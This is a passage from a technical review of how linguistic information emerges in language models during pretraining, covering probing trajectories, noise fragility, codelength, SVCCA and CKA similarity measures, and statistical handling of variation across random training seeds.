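$$\sum_{i} \alpha_i\, i.$$

A probe that relied equally on layers 2 and 6 would have a centre of gravity of 4. The centre of gravity dropped into the lower half of the model for every task between steps 100 and 1,000. It then climbed until the end of the steep phase at about step 10,000. The tasks then gradually separated until step 500,000. Syntactic tasks settled towards the middle layers, topic moved lower, and sentiment and inference moved higher.

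A similar ordering is well known from fully trained BERT models, where syntactic information tends to be in lower layers than semantic information. In MultiBERTs, the ordering developed long after the part-of-speech score had levelled off, so a study of a checkpoint at step 20,000 could find syntax in different layers. The five runs encoded the information at similar depths but in dissimilar subspaces.

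The centre of gravity can be misleading in two ways. At the first checkpoints, the dependency probe gave high weight to both early and late layers, so their average would suggest a middle layer that the probe hardly used. The weights also don't reflect vector length. A layer with vectors twice as long contributes twice as much at the same weight, so a change in vector length could shift the centre of gravity even if the information stayed in the same layers.

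### Late gains in individual classes

Dependencies improved slowly partly because some classes of relation kept improving for longer than others. Function-word relations had converged by the end of the steep phase, while nominal relations such as subjects and objects continued to improve. Relations between clauses converged later than the others, towards step 100,000, and modifiers improved more strongly from that point on. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues suggest that the model was then combining the syntax it had already learned with more distant context. They did not test this directly, for instance by comparing short and long dependencies of the same type.

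Nouns were the only part of speech to improve after the others had levelled off. The named-entity probe also improved late on people, organisations, products and events, but not on times and numbers. The late-improving classes are open-ended, so new words in them keep appearing throughout pretraining. Some of the late gain on "syntactic" tasks may therefore reflect knowledge of individual words. The general timing did not depend on the type of text. Probes trained on one type and tested on another, such as a dependency probe tested on tweets, scored lower but improved steeply over the same period.

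### Fine-tuning the checkpoints

Müller-Eberstein and colleagues also fine-tuned the whole model from checkpoints at steps 0, 1,000, 5,000, 20,000 and 2 million. For most tasks, the largest improvements came from pretraining between steps 1,000 and 20,000, consistent with the probing results. Models fine-tuned from step 20,000 mostly reached 90% to 95% of the best score, and those fine-tuned from step 5,000 scored below that. They conclude that pretraining beyond 10,000 steps is crucial, but they fine-tuned no checkpoints between steps 5,000 and 20,000, so the threshold could lie anywhere in that range.

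On part-of-speech tagging, a model fine-tuned from random parameters scored as well as one fine-tuned from the final pretraining checkpoint, but on dependencies, fine-tuned models were still improving substantially up to the last pretraining step. The amount of annotated data may explain some of this difference. The part-of-speech data had 115,812 training sentences and the dependency data had 12,543, so fine-tuning on parts of speech had over nine times as many sentences to make up for missing pretraining.

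### Adding noise until the probe fails

Reblitz-Richardson proposed another way to look past the plateau in accuracy. The main subject of that 2026 study is moral language, and it measures what it calls fragility. A researcher trains a linear probe on one layer, adds random noise to the test vectors, and increases the noise until accuracy falls below 60%, where guessing would give 50%. The critical noise for layer *l* is

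$$\sigma_l^* = \min\{\sigma : \text{accuracy on } h_l + \varepsilon < 0.6\}, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I),$$

with *σ* chosen from seven values between 0.1 and 100. A low value means that the encoding is fragile. The table gives averages over all 16 layers of the early OLMo 2 1B checkpoints, for the probe that distinguishes morally loaded words from neutral ones.

| Step | Accuracy (%) | Critical noise |
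|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.6 | 0.52 |
| 1,000 | 73.1 | 9.12 |
| 4,000 | 94.2 | 18.31 |
| 10,000 | 94.6 | 18.44 |
| 20,000 | 94.8 | 10.56 |
| 36,000 | 95.3 | 4.69 |

After step 10,000 accuracy hardly changes, but critical noise drops by about three quarters. Most of this drop comes from the size of the vectors, not from a more fragile encoding. Suppose every test vector lies at distance *m* on the correct side of the probe's boundary. Noise with standard deviation *σ* leaves a vector on that side with probability Φ(*m*/*σ*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so accuracy falls to 60% when *σ* is about 4*m*. If all the vectors double in length, *m* doubles and so does the critical noise, although the arrangement of the vectors is the same.

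Reblitz-Richardson identified this confound and repeated the analysis after rescaling each layer's vectors to a standard size at every checkpoint. The mean critical noise was then nearly flat, going from 13.8 at step 4,000 to 15.0 at step 36,000. Late layers had tolerated up to 14.7 times as much noise as early ones before rescaling, but the ratio stayed near 2 afterward. The remaining difference may reflect the shape of the vector distributions.

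The study still recommends the raw measure for comparisons within one layer, on the grounds that the scale there is fixed. That assumption is doubtful for comparisons across training. The raw and rescaled averages cover the same 16 layers, so rescaling could remove the raw decline only if the vectors in those layers changed size between checkpoints. Rescaled values are therefore safer for any comparison across checkpoints.

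Some evidence for the measure remains after the correction. Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned the checkpoint at step 1,000 on moral stories, on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", or on text without moral content. Probe accuracy was almost the same for all three models (74% to 75%), but the model trained on repeated statements was the most fragile. Rescaling removed about two thirds of the difference in fragility between the story and statement models. The remaining gap was 0.44, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.91, so the effect is small and uncertain.

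The study's grammaticality probe separates sentences such as "She handed the finished report" from versions with errors, such as "She handed finished the report". It did not reach onset, defined as an average accuracy of 70%, until step 6,000, and at step 36,000 its accuracy was still only 77%. The test's design could explain much of this delay. The probe receives the average of all the vectors in a sentence, which blurs word order, and many pairs differ only in word order. Across the study's four datasets, onset came later when a simple classifier was worse at separating the sentences by their words alone. Reblitz-Richardson measured critical noise only for the moral probes, so the study provides no evidence about whether syntactic encodings become more or less fragile.

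### What a shorter codelength shows

When codelength falls between two checkpoints, the same kind of probe can predict the same labels from the later checkpoint's vectors with a simpler rule, less data or more confidence. This is evidence that the labels have become easier to extract. It doesn't show that the vectors contain more information about the labels, because a code may compress them much less than the mutual information would allow.

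The measured change in codelength between checkpoints depends on the probe family. If an early checkpoint stores a label in a non-linear form and a later one stores it linearly, a linear probe's codelength will drop sharply, while that of a suitable non-linear probe may hardly change. In *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021) chose the best probe for each representation from linear probes and networks with one or two hidden layers. They ranked the combinations by Bayesian evidence, the probability of the labels averaged over the prior on the probe's weights. Linear probes seldom ranked highest for tagging and dependency relations, except with random vectors, where the best probe probably just predicted the most common label. Immer and colleagues warn that comparing representations with one fixed probe can mislead.

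Evidence and codelength are closely related. For the variational code,

$$L_{\text{var}} = -\log_2 p(y \mid x) + \mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \text{posterior}),$$

where *p*(*y* | *x*) is the evidence and the posterior is the exact distribution of the weights given the labels. The second term is the price of using *β* as an approximation. A codelength can therefore shrink because the labels fit the probe and prior better, or because the approximation happens to be closer at one checkpoint than at another.

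Description length also depends on the prior over the probe's weights. The prior in the MultiBERTs study ties together all the weights for the same input dimension, so a probe that uses few dimensions takes fewer bits to encode. A rotation that spreads the same information over many dimensions leaves the best linear accuracy unchanged but can lengthen the code. Some of the late compression in MultiBERTs might therefore reflect information becoming concentrated in fewer dimensions. Multiplying all the vectors by a constant should not affect this code, an advantage over raw critical noise. The prior's total probability is not finite, however, so the probe's code length is defined only up to an additive constant. This constant doesn't affect differences in bits between checkpoints, but it does affect ratios to the step-0 model.

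Codelength also depends on the size of the annotated dataset. If the two invented checkpoints had 10,000 tokens instead of 1,000, and each still needed the same number of bits per token for the data and the same total for the probe, their codelengths would be 3,500 and 3,200 bits. The later one would be only 9% shorter, compared with 38% before. The order can even reverse, as Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) show in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*. In their example, one representation contains the label with occasional errors, and another contains everything needed to compute it exactly by a complicated rule. The noisy label has the shorter code on a small dataset, but the exact representation does on a large one. Their alternative, surplus description length, counts only the loss above a target that the researcher sets in advance, so it doesn't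 keep growing with the dataset.

*Pareto Probing* (2020) plots the best accuracy available at each level of probe complexity instead of combining accuracy and complexity into one score. Such a plot would show whether a later checkpoint improves accuracy for all probes or only for simple ones.

How easily a probe can extract a feature may also matter for later training. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) builds on earlier work by Lovering and colleagues, who could predict how much a feature influenced a fine-tuned model's decisions from how extractable it was after pretraining and how much evidence the fine-tuning data gave for it. A checkpoint with a shorter codelength for syntactic labels might therefore be more likely to rely on syntax once fine-tuned. That would not show that the pretrained model already relies on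 syntax to predict words.

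## Comparing representations with SVCCA

Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) compares two sets of representations directly, whereas codelength, subspace angles and critical noise all require a probe trained on annotated text. The two sets can come from different checkpoints, different seeds or models trained for different tasks. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method and tested it mainly on image classifiers. *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA* (Saphra and Lopez, 2019) applied it to an LSTM after each pass through its training data.

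### The calculation

SVCCA starts from two matrices, *A* and *B*, with one row per token and one column per dimension. The rows must describe the same tokens in the same order, but the matrices can have different numbers of columns.

1. Subtract each column's mean.
2. Apply a singular value decomposition to each matrix. This finds perpendicular directions and ranks them by how much the vectors vary along them. Keep the top directions that together account for 99% of the variance. The reduced matrices, *A*′ and *B*′, have *m*<sub>A</sub> and *m*<sub>B</sub> columns.
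3. Find the weights *w* and *v* for which *A*′*w* and *B*′*v*, two lists with one number per token, have the highest possible correlation, *ρ*<sub>1</sub>. Then find the next-best pair, requiring each new list to be uncorrelated with the earlier ones from the same matrix. Continue until the narrower matrix has no directions left.
4. Average the correlations:

$$\bar{\rho} = \frac{1}{\min(m_A, m_B)} \sum_i \rho_i.$$

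A score of 1 means that every direction kept from the narrower matrix is an exact linear combination of the directions kept from the other. Each correlation is the cosine of a subspace angle, measured between the column spaces of the two matrices rather than between two probes.

Raghu and colleagues included the second step because many low-variance directions in neural networks are mostly noise. Their 99% rule can be read in two ways, because variance is proportional to the square of a singular value, but the formula in their appendix sums the unsquared values. If the singular values are 10 and 1, the top direction has 99.01% of the variance but only 91% of the sum, so the rule keeps one direction if it applies to variance and two if it applies to the sum.

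### What the score ignores

In the following invented example, each token has a vector of two numbers. In the original version, the first number separates nouns from verbs and the second separates plural from singular. The last row compares each version with the original.

| Token | Original | Rotated | Stretched | Rearranged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| keys | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | (10, 1) | (1, 1) |
| cabinet | (1, −1) | (1, 1) | (10, −1) | (1, −1) |
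| are | (−1, 1) | (−1, −1) | (−10, 1) | (−1, −1) |
| is | (−1, −1) | (1, −1) | (−10, −1) | (−1, 1) |
| SVCCA score | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Rotating the vectors does not change the score because canonical correlation can undo the rotation. After stretching, the direction that separates nouns from verbs has 99.01% of the variance, so SVCCA discards the direction for number. The remaining direction matches perfectly, so the score is still 1, even though SVCCA did not compare the information about number.

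In the rearranged version, the second number in each verb's vector has changed sign. The two correlations are 1 and 0. A linear probe for part of speech would classify every token correctly in all four versions, so probe accuracy can stay constant while the SVCCA score halves. The rearranged vectors still determine whether each word is singular or plural, but only a non-linear probe could recover this for nouns and verbs together.

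### An LSTM and its taggers

Saphra and Lopez trained a two-layer LSTM language model on 227 million tokens of lowercased English Wikipedia, after leaving out sentences with rare words. They trained it for 50 epochs, or passes through the data, and after each one they ran the model on test text and stored its representations.

They compared these representations with those of taggers, which were separate LSTMs trained from scratch to predict linguistic labels. Each tagger had an embedding layer of fixed word vectors and one recurrent layer. The main taggers predicted the label of the next word, because a language model uses its state at each word to predict the next one. Other taggers predicted the label of the current word.

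| Labels | Classes | Training tokens | Accuracy on next word (%) | Accuracy on current word (%) | Accuracy with shuffled labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, coarse | 17 | 665,000 | 50 | 93 | 21 |
| Parts of speech, fine | 36 | 943,000 | 51 | 95 | 14 |
| Semantic tags, coarse | 14 | 937,000 | 55 | 91 | 22 |
| Semantic tags, fine | 67 | 937,000 | 50 | 88 | 17 |
| Topic | 100 | 665,000 | 36 | 37 | 5 |

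Semantic tags mark distinctions that part-of-speech tags do not, such as whether a comma joins items or introduces an alternative. Each word's topic label is the Wikipedia article it came from. Accuracy on the next word is low partly because the taggers must predict its label without having the word as input.

Each SVCCA comparison paired layers of the same type, embedding with embedding and recurrent with recurrent, over the same 191,000 test tokens. The comparisons used one trained tagger per task for all 50 epochs, whereas a probe has to be retrained at each epoch. The SVCCA experiments took hours, while the probing experiments took days.

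### The ceiling and the floor

To find out how high a score they could expect, Saphra and Lopez trained a second language model on the same data from different initial parameters. They compared its final state with the first model's state at every epoch. The score rose during training but peaked near 0.64, and they did not expect similarity to any tagger to exceed that.

The 0.64 ceiling is a useful reference point, but scores can exceed it. SVCCA averages correlations over the smaller number of directions, so a tagger whose states vary in only a few directions could score higher if the language model shared them. The ceiling also relies on only one extra seed, so there is no estimate of how much it varies.

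Saphra and Lopez set a lower baseline by retraining each tagger on randomly shuffled labels. Similarity to these taggers was still above zero. They suggest that the structure of the input shapes a network's representations even when its labels are random. The evidence about a linguistic category is therefore the difference between the similarity scores for the real tagger and the shuffled one, much like selectivity.

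### Part of speech, topic and the embedding layer

The LSTM's recurrent layers were most similar to the coarse part-of-speech tagger. Similarity to the semantic taggers was lower, and similarity to the topic tagger was lowest and took longest to stabilise. Saphra and Lopez conclude that the model learned parts of speech early and continued to learn about topic later in training. In the first recurrent layer, similarity to every tagger fell at first and then rose. Saphra and Lopez suggest that this layer began with simple features useful for any language task, lost them, and then developed structure specific to each category.

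Similarity to the topic tagger stayed below similarity to its shuffled version. Saphra and Lopez infer that early in training the model discarded the context needed to identify a topic, and that similarity rose later because the model began to retain content words for longer. However, the shuffled tagger is another network, so its score is not a true minimum. A real topic tagger has to carry information across a whole article, which could make its states less like those of a next-word predictor even if the predictor's states also contained some topic information.

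At the embedding layer, the language model's representations were at first highly similar to those of all the taggers, but became less so as training went on. Saphra and Lopez attribute this to the language model replacing generally useful word properties with ones suited to its own task. The decline doesn't show that the embeddings lost information about parts of speech, because the SVCCA score, an average, falls when any shared direction weakens, whatever that direction encodes.

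The ranking of the categories is less certain than the difference in their timing. When the taggers labelled the current word instead of the next, similarity to the coarse part-of-speech tagger dropped sharply, and the finer part-of-speech tags gave the highest scores. The coarse part-of-speech and topic taggers were trained on Wikipedia articles from the language model's own training data, while the others were trained on a different corpus. Testing on that other corpus generally raised the scores, but the curves had similar shapes. The difference in training corpora doesn't affect the comparison between coarse parts of speech and topic, because both taggers used the same articles.

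### Were the probes really ineffective?

Saphra and Lopez also trained diagnostic classifiers, another name for probes, on the language model at each epoch. The probe curves were nearly flat, even though the model's predictions kept improving and its representations changed substantially. They concluded that diagnostic classifiers are "ineffective for understanding learning dynamics" and used only SVCCA in their remaining experiments.

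Later probing studies found steep rises early in training, and the LSTM study may have missed one because it saved the first state too late. This is an inference from its settings, not something Saphra and Lopez tested. Each batch had 40 sequences of 35 tokens, so one epoch took about

$$\frac{227{,}000{,}000}{40 \times 35} \approx 162{,}000 \text{ steps}.$$

By comparison, part-of-speech probes had nearly reached their final scores within 10,000 steps on MultiBERTs and 100,000 on ALBERT. If the LSTM learned at a similar rate per step, the rise ended before the first measurement.

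The comparison is less clear when training is measured in tokens. One LSTM epoch of 227 million tokens is more than the 133 million that the retrained MultiBERTs processed in 10,000 steps, but Pythia processed that many by about step 108, and its probe scores began to improve only around step 1,000. Neither conversion is exact, since the LSTM updated its parameters every 1,400 tokens and Pythia about every two million. Saving the first checkpoint too late is therefore a plausible explanation, but confirming it would require a rerun with several checkpoints in the first epoch.

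Another possible explanation is the choice of probe. Saphra and Lopez used a non-linear classifier, which could give a flat curve even with frequent checkpoints, as the pilot experiment with RoBERTa suggested. Running a linear probe on the same early checkpoints would help distinguish between the two explanations.

Neither explanation accounts for the changes in the SVCCA curves, which came from the same 50 states. But representations can keep changing after accuracy levels off, as they did in MultiBERTs. The LSTM results suggest that this probe's accuracy was insensitive to changes after the first epoch, but they don't show that probes in general cannot track learning.

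### Weighted correlations and kernel alignment

Greater sensitivity is not always an advantage, because some late movement in an SVCCA curve could have nothing to do with learning. In *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) compared image classifiers and recurrent language models during training with their final states. Many canonical correlations were still changing well after performance had levelled off. The 100 directions that had stabilised early remained stable, while the 100 least stable soon became uncorrelated with the representations at other times. Morcos and colleagues interpret the unstable directions as noise unnecessary to the network.

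An unweighted average gives these directions as much influence as any others. Projection-weighted CCA instead weights each correlation by how much of the original representation its direction accounts for:

$$\text{similarity} = \sum_i \alpha_i \rho_i, \qquad \alpha_i \propto \sum_j |\langle h_i, z_j \rangle|.$$

Here *z*<sub>j</sub> is a column of the first matrix, *h*<sub>i</sub> is the list of token values along canonical direction *i*, and the weights *α*<sub>i</sub> add up to 1. Suppose two directions have correlations of 1 and 0.2 and weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The plain average of the correlations is 0.6, while the weighted average is 0.92. The weighted average depends on which of the two representations is used to compute the weights. In a synthetic test with a known amount of shared structure, Morcos and colleagues found that projection weighting was more robust to noise than SVCCA,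 which did better than the plain average.

The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) lists both the mean correlation and the mean squared correlation as standard unweighted averages. If every correlation were 0.6, the first would give 0.6 and the second 0.36, so readers can interpret a value such as 0.64 only if they know which formula produced it.

Reporting the number of directions kept from each matrix would also reveal differences that the average correlation can miss. Raghu and colleagues describe a 50-dimensional representation that matches 50 directions of a 200-dimensional one. The other 150 directions may be noise or useful information, and canonical correlation alone does not distinguish the two. Singular value decomposition can remove them if they are low-variance noise, but the average is 1 with or without them, because SVCCA divides by 50 in both cases.

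Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, identified a more basic limit. They proved that a measure unaffected by any invertible linear transformation cannot distinguish between full-rank representations with at least as many dimensions as data points. In the four-token example, three independent dimensions would be enough to make every canonical correlation 1, because subtracting the mean removes one of the four degrees of freedom. The LSTM study's 191,000 test tokens are enough to avoid this problem, but a small set of hand-written sentences would not be.

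Kornblith and colleagues proposed centred kernel alignment (CKA). Its linear form, for matrices *X* and *Y* with centred columns, is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F \, \|Y^\top Y\|_F},$$

where ‖·‖<sub>F</sub> is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. CKA ignores rotation and uniform scaling, but not the stretching of individual directions. In the four-token example, it gives 1 for the rotated version, 0.71 for the stretched one and 0.5 for the rearranged one. High-variance directions dominate the score, so a syntactic distinction in a low-variance direction could change with little effect on it.

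To test the measures, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of an image network from different initial parameters and matched each layer in one copy to the most similar layer in another. Linear CKA found the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time, projection-weighted CCA 11.1%, and SVCCA 9.9% or 15.1%, depending on how it averaged the correlations. But all the measures did reasonably well on Transformers, so SVCCA's failure on image networks is weak evidence against using it on language models.

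### What similarity to a tagger implies

Saphra and Lopez reason that if a language model encodes a category, its representation must be similar to that of a model trained to predict the category. This does not follow. A linear classifier for 17 parts of speech depends on at most 16 directions. If a language model and a tagger each vary in 100 directions and share exactly those 16, with no correlation among the rest, the language model encodes the labels as well as the tagger does, but the SVCCA score is only

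$$\frac{16}{100} = 0.16.$$

The two models can also score high without sharing information about the category. For example, they could score 0.64 by sharing 64 directions that identify individual words but none that the tagger uses for its labels.

Similarity guarantees decodability only when the score is 1 and the tagger has no more directions than the language model. The tagger's state is then a linear function of the language model's, apart from the variance SVCCA discards at the start, so a linear probe could label words about as well as the tagger. An average score of 0.64 or less does not guarantee this.

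Saphra and Lopez defend the comparison because, they argue, it matches parts with the same role. A simple probe on an embedding may fail because only a recurrent layer can decode the information there. Comparing one embedding layer with another avoids that mismatch, so their measure can detect shared organisation that a probe would miss. A score above the shuffled floor is evidence that the labels contributed to this shared organisation, but not that the language model uses the labels.

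### Syntax and geometry in Pythia

Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, measured how much of a sentence's vector depends on its syntax. They avoided CKA, which had given weak signals for high-dimensional representations in earlier work. Their data consisted of 2,098 short sentences with 96 different sequences of parts of speech. "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush" share one of these sequences. Averaging the vectors of sentences with the same sequence should cancel out their meanings and leave a syntactic centroid, *S*. For a sentence with vector *X*, the share of its squared length that lies along this centroid is

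$$\frac{(X \cdot S)^2}{|X|^2\,|S|^2}.$$

For meaning, the study averaged the representations of translations of the same sentence into six languages. It applied both measures to checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and took the highest value across layers.

The syntactic share reached roughly half very early in training, with a surge at step 512, or about 1.1 billion tokens. This surge came before probe scores in the smaller Pythia models began to improve. The semantic share grew gradually later in training.

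A larger share does not necessarily mean more syntactic information, because the share could also peak when the vectors contain little else. The distribution across layers at step 512 differed from that of the finished model, and Acevedo and colleagues leave this difference for future work. The late rise of the semantic share is also hard to interpret. They removed any overlap with the syntactic centroid from the semantic centroid, so information common to both counted as syntax. Pythia also does not officially support the six languages, and the rise may have been late because the model was slow to learn them.

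In *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models*, Domenichelli, Macocco and colleagues (2026) examined intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which representations vary. They estimated it for each short text from its 1,000 nearest neighbours among 15,000 other texts. They then trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to predict the estimated dimension from 46 features, such as text length, word frequency, and the proportions of nouns and subjects. The table gives *R*² for Pythia-6.9B, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

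| Step | Layer 2 | Layer 16 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.146 | 0.197 | 0.183 |
| 8,000 | 0.167 | 0.479 | 0.396 |
| 21,000 | 0.199 | 0.522 | 0.291 |
| 55,000 | 0.184 | 0.523 | 0.284 |
| Final | 0.256 | 0.505 | 0.263 |

The largest change, between steps 512 and 8,000, overlaps with the rise in syntactic probe scores in the smaller Pythia models. However, the best predictor in layer 16 at step 8,000 was the number of sentences in the text. Shuffling it reduced *R*² by 0.584, enough to make the predictions worse than guessing the average. By step 21,000, the leading features were word length and the proportions of pronouns, proper nouns and common nouns. The early change is therefore due in large part to a surface property of the text, and the grammatical features became prominent somewhat later.

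These features also vary with genre. Texts with many common nouns and long words tended to have low intrinsic dimension and resembled technical writing, while those with more pronouns and subjects resembled narrative. Five checkpoints are too few to show when the change happened. A second model, Apertus-8B, doesn't help date it because its first checkpoint comes after 210 billion tokens, or about step 100,000 in Pythia. At that checkpoint, *R*² in its middle layer was already 0.446, and it stayed between 0.408 and 0.446 until training ended at 15 trillion tokens.

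## Accounting for differences between random seeds

Most of the trajectories described so far come from a single training run. A different seed would give a somewhat different trajectory, so researchers need several runs to tell which features come from the training procedure and which come from the seed.

### What a seed fixes

The seed determines the initial parameters, the data order and, in a masked model, which words the model has to predict. In PolyPythias it also changes the contents of the training sequences, because the software shuffles whole documents before packing them into fixed-length sequences. Training a probe involves random choices too, so a probe has its own seed.

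The initial parameters and the data order can each produce nearly as much variation as both together. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained five 300-million-parameter models for each of three conditions. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0076 when only the initial parameters varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two sources had simply added up, the last figure would have been

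$$\sqrt{0.0076^2 + 0.0072^2} \approx 0.0105.$$

A small change of either kind is apparently enough to make training proceed differently. With five models per condition, the three figures are too close to rank.

Whether data order or initial parameters matter more may depend on the measurement. Van der Wal and colleagues released extra 160-million-parameter runs that vary only one or the other. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) used these runs in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* to study which kinds of text moved a model towards its final parameters, and found that data order made somewhat more difference. In MultiBERTs, the initial parameters had the larger effect on the directions that probes relied on, but they were compared with a slight change to the corpus rather than a change in data order.

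Fixing the seed does not guarantee an identical run, since hardware can add the same numbers in a different order and round the result differently. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) studied a 12,000-parameter model and found that, for a sixth of the seeds, these rounding differences decided whether the model learned to generalise. Whether they matter as much in large models is an open question.

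### What error bars over test sentences leave out

Suppose a probe labels 90% of 10,000 test words correctly. If the words were independent, the standard error would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{10{,}000}} = 0.003,$$

or 0.3 points. This is how much the score would typically vary if the researcher tested the same probe on other words. It says nothing about a second training run, which might score 87%.

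With *n*<sub>s</sub> runs and *n*<sub>x</sub> test items, the variance of the average score is approximately

$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{n_s} + \frac{\sigma_x^2}{n_x} + \frac{\sigma_{sx}^2}{n_s n_x}.$$

Here *σ*<sub>s</sub> measures differences in overall score between runs, *σ*<sub>x</sub> measures differences in difficulty between items, and *σ*<sub>sx</sub> measures how far runs differ in the items they get right. Adding test items shrinks the last two terms but not the first. If runs typically differ by two points, the score from a single run is uncertain by at least two points, however large the test set.

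How much runs vary depends on the measure. In MultiBERTs, Sellam and colleagues found that accuracy at linking pronouns to occupations was fairly stable, at 62.6% with a margin of 1.2 points, but a measure of gender bias on the same sentences ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy between 1.3-billion-parameter models, even with the data order fixed, though scores on HellaSwag were relatively stable.

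Grammar scores can be unstable across seeds. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether training on artificial bracket sequences before ordinary text helps a language model. Across three seeds at the 3B scale, the average gain on downstream tasks stayed between 1.7 and 1.9 points, but the effect on the grammar benchmark BLiMP ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points. The BLiMP scores of models trained without the bracket sequences differed by 1.6 points. A researcher with only one seed could have concluded that the bracket training harmed grammar or that it helped, depending on the seed.

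### Resampling seeds and test items together

Sellam and colleagues designed the Multi-Bootstrap to account for both kinds of uncertainty. An ordinary bootstrap draws repeatedly from the data with replacement, so that some items appear twice and others not at all, and checks how much the result changes. The Multi-Bootstrap does this for runs and test items at once:

1. Draw *n*<sub>s</sub> runs with replacement from the *n*<sub>s</sub> available.
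2. Draw *n*<sub>x</sub> test items with replacement, and use this same set for every run drawn.
3. Average the scores over the drawn runs and items.
4. Repeat, for example 1,000 times. The spread of the averages estimates the uncertainty of the original average.

To compare two training procedures, the researcher calculates the difference between them in each repetition. The p-value for an improvement is the share of repetitions in which the difference goes the other way.

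Sellam and colleagues applied the method to two treatments for gender bias, both of which train BERT on text with swapped gendered pronouns. One treatment adds 50,000 steps to an existing model, and the other trains a new model from scratch. Training from scratch gave a lower average bias score, 0.192 against 0.256. The strength of the evidence for this difference depended on what they resampled:

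| Resampled | p-value |
|---|---|
| Seeds and occupations | 0.132 |
| Seeds only | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | 0.053 |

The difference was not statistically significant once the bootstrap accounted for the test's small sample of 60 occupations as well as the variation between seeds. Resampling only seeds would have made the difference look well established.

The same method suits probe trajectories. Two checkpoints of one run share a seed, so comparisons should be paired, with the same runs and sentences drawn for both checkpoints. Suppose three runs score 90, 92 and 94 at step 20,000, and 91, 93 and 95 respectively at step 100,000. The ranges overlap, but every run improved by one point, and only a paired analysis takes this into account. If researchers train several probes on each checkpoint with different probe seeds, they should first average the scores within each run, because training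 more probes doesn't increase the number of pretraining runs.

Only five MultiBERTs runs have intermediate checkpoints, so a bootstrap can draw just 126 different combinations of runs, and it underestimates the standard error due to seeds by about 11%. The theorem supporting the method assumes many runs and a score that is an average over test items, such as accuracy. Sellam and colleagues conjecture that the method also works for some other scores, but it is poorly suited to onsets, which can jump when one checkpoint's score changes slightly.

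### Ten seeds at each of five sizes

PolyPythias adds training runs to the original Pythia models, giving ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Van der Wal and colleagues trained the same kind of probe as in the MultiBERTs study on seven of that study's nine tasks: parts of speech, dependency relations, coreference, named entities, semantic tags, sentiment and topic.

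Scores rose steeply between steps 1,000 and 10,000, and this rise looked similar across seeds at every model size, though larger models reached higher scores. Scores for most tasks then stayed level, except in the smaller models, where they sometimes fell late in training.

Van der Wal and colleagues also report an average correlation of 0.99 between the F1 trajectories of different model sizes. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the models' scores rise at the same steps. They joined the curves for all seven tasks before calculating the correlation, so two models that both score high on parts of speech and low on harder tasks would correlate strongly even if their scores rose at somewhat different steps.

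Similar scores can also conceal different answers. To compare runs question by question, van der Wal and colleagues used Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where *p*<sub>o</sub> is the share of questions on which two runs agree and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the share expected by chance. On multiple-choice benchmarks, kappa peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. With four equally common answers, a kappa of 0.5 means that two runs choose the same answer 62.5% of the time. The early peak probably reflects shared mistakes, since the models' answers at that point were still poor.

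*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found a related pattern in next-word predictions. It measured the Kullback-Leibler divergence between different PolyPythias runs' next-token probabilities. Until about step 16, all runs gave nearly equal probability to every token. By step 256, they had converged on predicting tokens by how common they are, largely ignoring context. Between steps 256 and 2,000, the runs began to use context and diverged sharply, although each kept getting better at prediction. After that, runs of the larger models slowly became more alike again, while runs of the smallest hardly did.

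The probe scores therefore started to rise while the runs' predictions were becoming less similar. Runs agreed more on function words, such as determiners and prepositions, than on nouns, verbs and adjectives. The pattern was broadly the same on BLiMP as on ordinary text.

### The two outlier runs

Two of the 410-million-parameter runs, seeds 3 and 4, were outliers. Their final benchmark accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the mean for that size, and both had loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in training loss. No other run in the suite met this criterion.

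Van der Wal and colleagues also sorted the checkpoints into five states by parameter statistics such as the size and spread of the weights. Stable runs passed through the states in order, while the two outliers returned to earlier ones. The outliers' parameters began to deviate long before their benchmark scores dropped, but this was little use as an early warning because reliably predicting a run's final performance took at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

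Van der Wal and colleagues plot only the mean and standard deviation of probe scores across seeds, so it is unknown whether syntactic labels became harder to decode in the outlier runs after the spikes. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) report in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* that the spikes came at about steps 83,000 and 123,000, and that the number of neurons needed to control subject-verb agreement rose sharply at the same points. Probe scores had mostly levelled off by step 10,000, so any effect of the spikes should appear in the plateau. All the checkpoints are public, so researchers could test this by probing the two runs separately.

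Outliers can also affect studies that are not about them. Fehlauer and colleagues used seeds 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. These include one of the two unstable runs, which may have lowered the agreement they measured at 410 million parameters late in training.

### Similar scores, different directions

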